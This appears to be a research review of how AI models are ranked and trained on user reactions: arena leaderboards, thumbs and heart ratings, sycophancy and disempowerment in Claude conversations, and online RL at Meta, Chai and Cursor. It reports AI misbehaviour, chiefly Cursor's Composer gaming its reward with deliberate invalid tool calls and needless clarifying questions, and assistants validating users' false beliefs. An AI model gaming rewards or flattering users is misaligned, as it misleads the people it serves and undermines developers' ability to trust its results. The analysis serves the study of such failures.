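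LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that an earlier estimate of about 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that LMArena's estimate came from simulating identical submissions, which only luck could separate, while Singh and colleagues assumed that the versions differed in strength. LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little. It also argues that a larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. But votes can only identify the model that voters like best, and if they like it partly for its presentation, the company will be selecting for presentation too.

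The dispute also concerned fairness. Singh and colleagues said only a few companies had known that they could test many versions. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. LMArena replied that any developer could test many versions, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It also stressed that it published scores only for released models. Willison objected that this did not address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep the most popular.

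Companies can also learn from the arena's conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To test the effect of this data, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result is good evidence that a model can improve on arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere, but it does not show whether the model learned the style that judges prefer or became better at the kinds of questions arena visitors ask.

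Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a model ranked before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena treats scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address the mismatch in the Llama 4 case and much of the advantage from luck. But companies may still test several versions in private and release the one that voters prefer, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

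Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download a file, express disapproval or try again. These signals need as much care as votes. At first, the score for responding to correction counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score and an agent that made none earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to include every turn it can judge.

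## What ratings in deployed assistants record

People use a deployed assistant to get answers, and few stop to rate them, unlike visitors to an arena, who come to compare models. To learn what users think, a company has to rely on the few who leave ratings or infer users' opinions from what they write next.

### Who rates, and how often

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample used the thumbs buttons to rate about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments (2.5%) shown by an AI system that reviews research papers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports thumbs ratings on 4.8% of messages from BlenderBot 3, a research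 chatbot from Meta, although 31% of the chatbot's users rated at least one message.

Nam and colleagues think developers rate so little because they have no reason to interrupt their work. Button design may also put people off. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the feedback tools of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Common problems were hard-to-find tools, unclear wording and little attention to what users would gain from giving feedback. A company that fixes these problems will probably get more ratings, and from different people, so its approval rate could change after a redesign even if the model stays the same.

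There is little public data on who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men, though these figures partly reflect recruitment through AI forums, social media and a paid survey site. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's buttons encourage individuals to judge single answers quickly, and discourage discussion of wider social or ethical concerns. Still, they note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5.

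Clicks on the same button can record opposite reactions. Users of the paper-reviewing system could mark a comment as resolved, and they did so for 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Many people apparently clicked "resolve" to dismiss a comment they disagreed with, not to show that they had acted on it. A developer who trained the system to produce resolved comments would therefore be rewarding some that users had voted down.

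### Reactions in the next message

A user's next message can contain a judgement of the last answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages. It found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of all turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model's label was right 75% of the time. An early version classified pasted error messages as anger, so the team added a step that separated them from the developer's own words.

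How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on what they count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) defined feedback broadly, with five categories: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something that was missing. They labelled by hand 34 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They counted 30 of the 34 second user messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards. Almost all of it was negative. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which may mean that the plot was inadequate, or that the user thought of the label only after seeing it.

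*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition on the same source. GPT-4 checked 148,715 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a factual correction or a demand for revision. It found at least one sign in 12.8% of them. Results also depend on the classifier's instructions. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) prompts a model to classify the user's last message as positive or negative, and to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral. Nam and colleagues classed about three quarters of all turns as neutral, so a rule like this could count many ordinary messages as negative.

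Automatic detection is also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback messages in conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. GPT-4 did better with the narrower definition. It agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other, though less well on dissatisfaction than on satisfaction.

Written reactions are mostly negative, whereas thumbs ratings are more often positive. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. In Google's logs, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. But 59% of the votes on the paper reviews were positive, as were 54% of BlenderBot's thumbs and about 80% of the Claude ratings discussed below. The comparison is rough because these products have different users and tasks. A plausible reason for the difference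 is that a user who wants a better answer has to write what is wrong with the first one, while a satisfied user can leave. Two teams at the same company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model if one reads messages and the other counts thumbs.

Long conversations are also not necessarily good ones. At Google, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Longer conversations give users more chances to complain, which may explain some of the difference, but a company that treats length as a sign of interest will count many frustrated users among its most interested. Tone also predicted poorly whether developers came back. Those who had written more positively over four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2%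 of the variation.

Users can praise an answer for reasons other than its quality. Liu and colleagues also studied conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying so that it would continue. In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because people were pleased to see a difficult request handled well. A classifier that records only "positive" cannot distinguish these cases.

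### Whether training on implicit feedback helps

Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest method used only whether the user had reacted positively or negatively, and trained the model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. The other methods trained the small models to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, either to random prompts or to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. One version also included the complaint in GPT-4o-mini's prompt. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

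| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

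Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions. On the longer ones, both models did best after imitating answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to random prompts without user feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow such prompts less closely. Much of the improvement evidently came from copying a stronger model. User feedback often contains too little information to help much. *Feedback by Design* quotes typical messages such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural".

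Shi and colleagues report more success with 20,281 pairs of answers built from conversations in which users had expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In the main version, the rejected answer was the one the user had complained about. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, then wrote the preferred answer. It was also instructed to keep the answer safe, because some users wanted harmful content. Training Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on these pairs raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 24.3% to 34.9%.

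However, pairs that GPT-4 wrote and judged without any user reactions raised the same model to 32.5%, so user feedback accounted for only about two of the ten points gained. For another model, Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback did slightly better (40.6% against 39.4%). User feedback had a clearer advantage when Qwen 2 wrote its own answers for training (42.6% against 38.3%), but GPT-4 had discarded pairs from that version that didn't fit the user's apparent wishes. GPT-4 also detected the complaints, summarised the wishes and judged the results, so the experiment partly measures how well a model learns GPT-4's idea of what users want.

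The choice of signal also affects behaviour in ways that an overall score can hide. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several signals from a deployed chatbot's logs. Annotators preferred answers produced using one length-based signal over the baseline's by 12 points. But signals that favoured longer conversations also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, especially the signal that predicted whether the user would reply, perhaps because provoking people can get a reply. A signal that combined length with joy in the user's response cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

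### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The studies of implicit feedback mostly examine whether a user's reaction reveals a good answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether users approve of conversations that may be bad for them. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, and one of his three co-authors worked at Anthropic, and the data come from the company's assistant, Claude.

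They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A chat log rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms:

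- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the user's neighbours are part of a surveillance plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values, for example by sending romantic messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

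Each form has four levels, from none to severe. Asking for a second opinion or for help with a technical task does not in itself count as disempowering. A user can get potentially disempowering help without being harmed, just as a patient can follow a doctor's advice and be glad they did.

To estimate how common this is, the team analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so no person had to read them. Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Counting moderate cases too, the three forms together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

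False beliefs most often developed through sycophantic validation, in which users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant confirmed it, and the users built on the confirmation. Assistants seldom invented the beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because users who later regret something may never tell the assistant.

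### How users rated these conversations

The approval figures come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three forms of disempowerment potential, this share was higher in conversations where the potential was moderate or severe.

Among conversations where harm had apparently occurred, those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs also had more positive ratings than the baseline, while those with signs of distorted value judgements or actions had far fewer. Users who adopted false beliefs sometimes acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, and most still believed what they had been told. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the study, is therefore too broad in saying that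 users tend to rate conversations poorly when they seem to have acted on them.

The low ratings also offer only limited reassurance. The researchers often identified distorted actions and value judgements by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to choose thumbs-down. The result shows that ratings can reflect a harm once the user has recognised it. It provides little evidence about harms that nobody has recognised, and people inherently find it hard to notice their own false beliefs.

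The higher ratings do not establish that disempowerment causes approval. The data include only people who chose to rate, and they may differ from other users, much as hearts in the earlier example came disproportionately from goodbyes. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a useful answer in the same conversation as a troubling one. Users also saw no alternative replies, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a firm instruction to leave their partner might have been just as happy with a reply that helped them think it through.

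Timing could also contribute to the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in late 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period. More of the flagged conversations came from the later months, when users rated everything more highly, so they would score above that average even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. If every flagged conversation had come from the month with the highest ratings, timing alone would produce a gap of about four points. A shift from coding to personal advice is not the explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern across different subjects.

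It is unclear why disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations. It increased most from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had fewer coding failures to rate, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. The rated conversations would then look more disempowering even if Claude's behaviour had not changed.

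The study also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how disempowering its conversations were. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence of what users want, because any two quantities that both rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

### What a reward model did with the same problem

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew one from a smaller model told to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each conversation without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported disempowerment.

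The team used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to see which replies a reward model would select. The reward model was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. As N grew, the share of disempowering replies among the selected replies changed little. For comparison, the researchers also simulated two reward models, one that always picked a disempowering reply where it could and one that always avoided them.

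This result is evidence against the simple account in which users prefer disempowering answers, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation amplifies it. If the reward model had learned a strong preference for such answers, their share should have risen with N. But the result also gives no reason to rely on the reward model for protection. If it had learned to penalise disempowering answers, it would have selected fewer of them as N grew. Instead, it sometimes scored them above available answers that were not disempowering. If a new version of the assistant became more disempowering for some other reason, this reward model would do little to correct it.

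The test used only artificial prompts chosen to provoke the problem. Picking the best of 32 is also milder than much reinforcement learning, so the test could miss an increase that appears only under stronger optimisation. The researchers did not test a reward model trained only on thumbs ratings, which could behave quite differently from one also trained to be honest and harmless.

The grader was noisy, too. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes did so because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best" to the same advice. In one example from the study, a user with a report due has not eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies say to eat first, then return to the report. The grader labelled the reply that stopped there disempowering, but the reward model gave it 0.84, compared with −0.14 for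 the reply that ended by asking what sounded more doable. Many people would also prefer the reply with the higher score. A hungry person who asks the assistant to decide about lunch loses little when it does, and an assistant trained to avoid every such reply could become tiresome without protecting anybody.

### Users who notice flattery

Some users recognise and dislike sycophancy, as their posts outside the product show. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, posted between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, then read a selection closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

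People described several ways of testing the assistant. Some asked another chatbot the same question, or repeated the question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. One person who used ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else when asking about their own work. These methods require the user to be suspicious already, and most take more effort than tapping a rating button.

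About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern, for example that constant agreement could worsen anxiety or encourage people to cut themselves off from friends. This figure does not measure how many ChatGPT users worry about sycophancy, because the researchers searched for posts on the subject, only a small minority of users post on forums, and word lists miss some complaints and misread others. The posts are mainly about ChatGPT, so they do not contradict the ratings of Claude. They show that approval of flattery is far from universal, and that some people object to it even when it suits them.

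Much of this objection may never appear in a company's preference data. Many posters dealt with flattery by telling the assistant to adopt a critical persona or by rewording their prompts. If that works, the user may well give the blunter answer a thumbs-up and leave the earlier, flattering ones unrated. When a user pitches a bad business idea to test whether the assistant will praise it, the exchange may look in the logs like a sincere request with a satisfactory answer.

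Noshin and colleagues also found that posters dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out agreeable answers for emotional support, and some described them as helpful. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be misguided. Their evidence comes from self-reports, which are a good guide to whether people felt comforted but a weaker guide to whether they were better off months later. Posters also warned that the same groups were the most likely to become dependent on the assistant's approval.

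## Trials that trained models on live user reactions

Logs show which answers users liked, but not how training on those reactions changes a model. To measure that, a developer has to train versions that differ only in how much weight the reactions get, then give them to randomly chosen users. Companies rarely publish such trials. Meta has described one for its general assistant in detail, and Cursor has described a system that retrains a coding model several times a day.

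### Meta's trial with hearts

Meta AI's users could press and hold a message to give it a heart. They did so for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a chat warmly, and most often in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. A classifier trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that no answer gets a heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. The higher share of hearts multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 110 for every answer, so it should leave the ranking of answers unchanged. On later conversations, the trained model scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

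The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training gave every version a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, which came from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the A/B test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
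|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 and 1,280. The larger increase is far greater than chance would produce. The smaller one has a confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%, calculated as if every prompt were independent. Because one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, the real interval is wider and may include zero.

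The versions trained on heart reactions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The scores for helpfulness and safety both got worse, although Han and colleagues write that their training maintained them. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. If the scores are on the usual scale, drops of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the new answer to the baseline's in about 48% and 44% of comparisons. The increase in safety violations is small and reported without a margin of error. One possible cause is that users seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. The team tried to filter such cases out of the heart data, but this had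 little effect on the reward model.

### Where the goodbyes came from

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended chats for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye in every reply. The reward model also gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, though some of the missing questions were stock phrases such as "How can I help you further?"

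Han and colleagues trace the goodbyes to the training data. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training then increased goodbyes fourfold. The formal models predict this kind of amplification when the KL penalty is weak.

The button's design may also have contributed. A long press takes some effort, and people may make that effort mainly when they have finished and feel grateful. The results cannot confirm this, because every version in the trial had the same button. Thumbs-ups on Meta's AI characters also clustered at the end of conversations, which suggests that people might close chats with a heart even if it took a single tap. A company could test the design's effect by putting a heart button under every answer for half of its users, then training one model on each group's hearts.

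The additional goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase, since they would have raised the total by only about 2% if they earned hearts at the old rate. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a flaw. Counting hearts does not distinguish a user who came for company and got more of what they wanted from one who asked a medical question and got the same information in a warmer tone, or worse information.

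As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. In the trial, each reward had its own set of prompts, so the reward on the heart prompts seems not to have penalized needless goodbyes, and only the KL penalty discouraged them.

### What hearts predict

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. New users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. This estimate adjusts for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent and how often they generated images. A thumbs-up ratio 10 points higher was associated with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher with 7% lower odds.

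People who already like an assistant will probably both leave hearts and return, so the correlation does not show that getting more hearts makes people come back. Even if more hearts did make people return, the effect would be tiny. The strongest training raised the share of answers with a heart by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% at the rate in Meta's regression. The trial did not report retention, which would have tested this directly.

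Meta also argues that the reward model predicts how users will react. The team had it score ten models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each model had produced in an A/B test. With only ten models, the underlying correlation is uncertain but still high, plausibly between 0.80 and 0.99.

However, Meta had not optimised any of those ten models for hearts, and predictions can fail once training exploits the reward model's errors. The trial provides a rough check of this: the reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but chance could explain the differences. The reward model still seems to have predicted hearts fairly well at this level of optimisation, even though goodbyes became more common.

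Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone and style. A false answer that pleased its reader would still count as a success in both the retention figures and the correlation with hearts.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, 2026), a later study from Meta, examines how such predictions fail. Li describes three conditions that must all hold: the recorded behaviour has to reflect the outcome the company wants, the classifier has to work on a new model's answers, and the average score has to match the effect in a live experiment. Li compares offline and online results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments and checks whether their confidence intervals support the same decision. This is a more practical test than a correlation, which can be high even if the score often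 picks the wrong one of two similar models. Li's outcome is still engagement, so agreement between offline and online results would not establish that users benefit either.

### Training for longer conversations

Two years before Meta's trial, the chatbot company Chai was already choosing replies for their effect on use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes how Chai trained reward models to predict whether a user would send another message, ask for a new reply, or both, and used them to choose replies through best-of-N sampling. In the longest test, Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a version without a reward model.

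| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerating replies | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that would keep the user talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least for retention. A company that used conversation length as a faster measure in place of retention would have picked the wrong version. The trial is also better evidence than Meta's regression for the claim that selecting for user reactions can bring people back, because Chai gave different versions to separate groups and compared them.

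Ratings were less useful. About 84% of Chai's star ratings were the maximum of four, so most of the information was in the low ratings. A reward model that predicted whether users would give four stars made no clear difference to conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points), while one that predicted whether they would give at least three raised it by 9.8%.

Chai treated engagement as the goal because its product is entertainment, and the trial measured use rather than what the characters said. Its simplest label was whether the user replied at all. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* tested the same signal, with crowdworkers instead of live users judging the results, and found that it produced more controversial messages than any other signal tested. Choosing among 20 candidate replies by this signal raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, and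 of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers did not prefer these messages to the ordinary chatbot's. Every signal tested also made the chatbot ask for information more often. The researchers thought releasing the new model and collecting fresh reactions might correct such excesses, but they did not try it.

People may also keep talking for reasons that a responsible company would not want to encourage. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was predicted to be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. Users may already have been attached before these messages, so the messages may not have caused the extra length, but a reward model trained on conversation length could still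 learn to favour them.

### Coding tools that learn from accepted edits

In a code editor, users react as part of their work, for example by pressing a key to accept a suggestion from Cursor's Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

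0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the best policy makes a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things. The threshold is a design decision about how many interruptions a developer should put up with, and the users' reactions do not determine it.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from showing them fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

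Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learns from a wider range of reactions. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs tests before release. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

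Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so making one never earned a negative reward. When Composer tried a task it was likely to fail, the failures made it less likely to try again, and the probability of an invalid call could grow instead. Composer learned to make invalid calls on hard tasks, and Cursor responded by counting them as negative examples. Tab's reward also makes showing nothing better than showing a suggestion the user will probably reject, but Cursor intended this.

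In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many questions. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

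In two trials, what the system recorded skewed how often the assistant asked questions. Meta's assistant, trained on users' heart reactions, asked too few because users put hearts on farewells more often than on questions. Cursor's Composer asked too many because its reward could penalise a bad edit but not a needless question.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the text that developers ended up with. When a developer moves on from a passage, the system treats the text left there as the completion the model should have offered. Another language model then trims it to a length a person can check within seconds. Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

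The share of all code that came from the model rose much less than the acceptance rate, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the higher acceptance rate may therefore reflect shorter and better-timed suggestions, since the team also trained the model to offer nothing in some places and reduced the number of very long completions in the data. Because the system was changing over this period, the monthly figures do not isolate the effect of the users' corrections.

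A correction contains far more information than a heart reaction and is less influenced by an answer's layout or charm. But the final text can include suggestions that the developer accepted without much thought, and training on it would then teach the model to repeat its own mistakes. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code developers keep may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround.

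### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt at cheating works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better.

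The last claim is true, but it applies only if the reward captures everything users want. Such a reward would leave nothing to exploit, and Composer exploited at least two gaps in Cursor's. The claim about users is stronger, though Cursor's own examples support it poorly. Cursor discovered the needless questions through monitoring, not through many user complaints. The published measures could even have hidden the problem, because a model that edits only when it is safe to do so will have a larger share of its edits persist, so someone had to check how often it was editing at all.

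Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions of Meta's AI characters released after launch increased both the share of days on which people used the characters and the amount of use per active user. The exception was version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. In the live test, however, the share of days barely changed and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

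Meta then capped the reward model's preference for a new version at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. It used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers for the model to imitate, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. This was partly because the predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer.

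Offline results also gave a warning, since the reward model rated version 12 better only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The live test caught the overfitting because it made the model less engaging. If overfitting had made the model more flattering or habit-forming, use might have gone up, and the change would have counted as an improvement in the test.

Cursor is right that simulations have weaknesses of their own. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible because a model can sometimes detect a fake one. Cursor also says in its account of Composer 2.5 that creating artificial tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected reward hacking. Real users are a valuable check on this training, which is a reason to watch their reactions but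 does not by itself justify training on them. Once a reaction becomes part of the reward, training pushes the model to produce it by any means that works, so the reaction becomes less useful as an independent check.

Users also can't react to harm they don't notice. Code with a security hole can run correctly and stay in a project for years. Dong and colleagues filtered passwords and similar credentials out of their training data, even though the data came from code that professional developers had left in place. Some edits work at first but make the program harder to change a year later, when nobody will connect the trouble with a particular suggestion. Others harm people who never use the editor and so can't send a dissatisfied follow-up, such as customers whose data leaks.

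In chat, live reactions are least likely to reveal harms that please the user. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to object, and one who gradually stops checking the assistant's work may find the assistant more convenient every week. Live reactions best expose reward hacking that soon gets in the user's way. For example, they would catch a coding agent that keeps breaking the build much sooner than one that quietly weakens a test.

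### When agents work for hours between reactions

Composer's users currently react within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This seems plausible for software that the user can run straight away, since a finished program that fails is harder to excuse than an odd-looking line of code.

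The developer, however, has to work out which of the agent's many steps led to the user's verdict. If an agent takes 300 steps and the user rejects the result, the cause may be a single wrong assumption early on, but the simplest training method would discourage all 300. Dong and colleagues expect the same difficulty in coding projects that last days or weeks, where it is unclear which suggestion contributed to the final code. Fewer verdicts also mean more noise, and Jackson and colleagues already need large batches of data to see any progress.

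Long tasks also conflict with rapid retraining. If Cursor releases a version every five hours and a task takes six, the version that did the work has been replaced before the user sees the result. Jackson and colleagues want data from the current version because training on an older version's data makes over-optimisation more likely. They are adapting their method to slower feedback, while Cursor's product page still describes several new versions a day. For long tasks, the company will have to release less often, accept older data, or ask users to react while the agent is still working.

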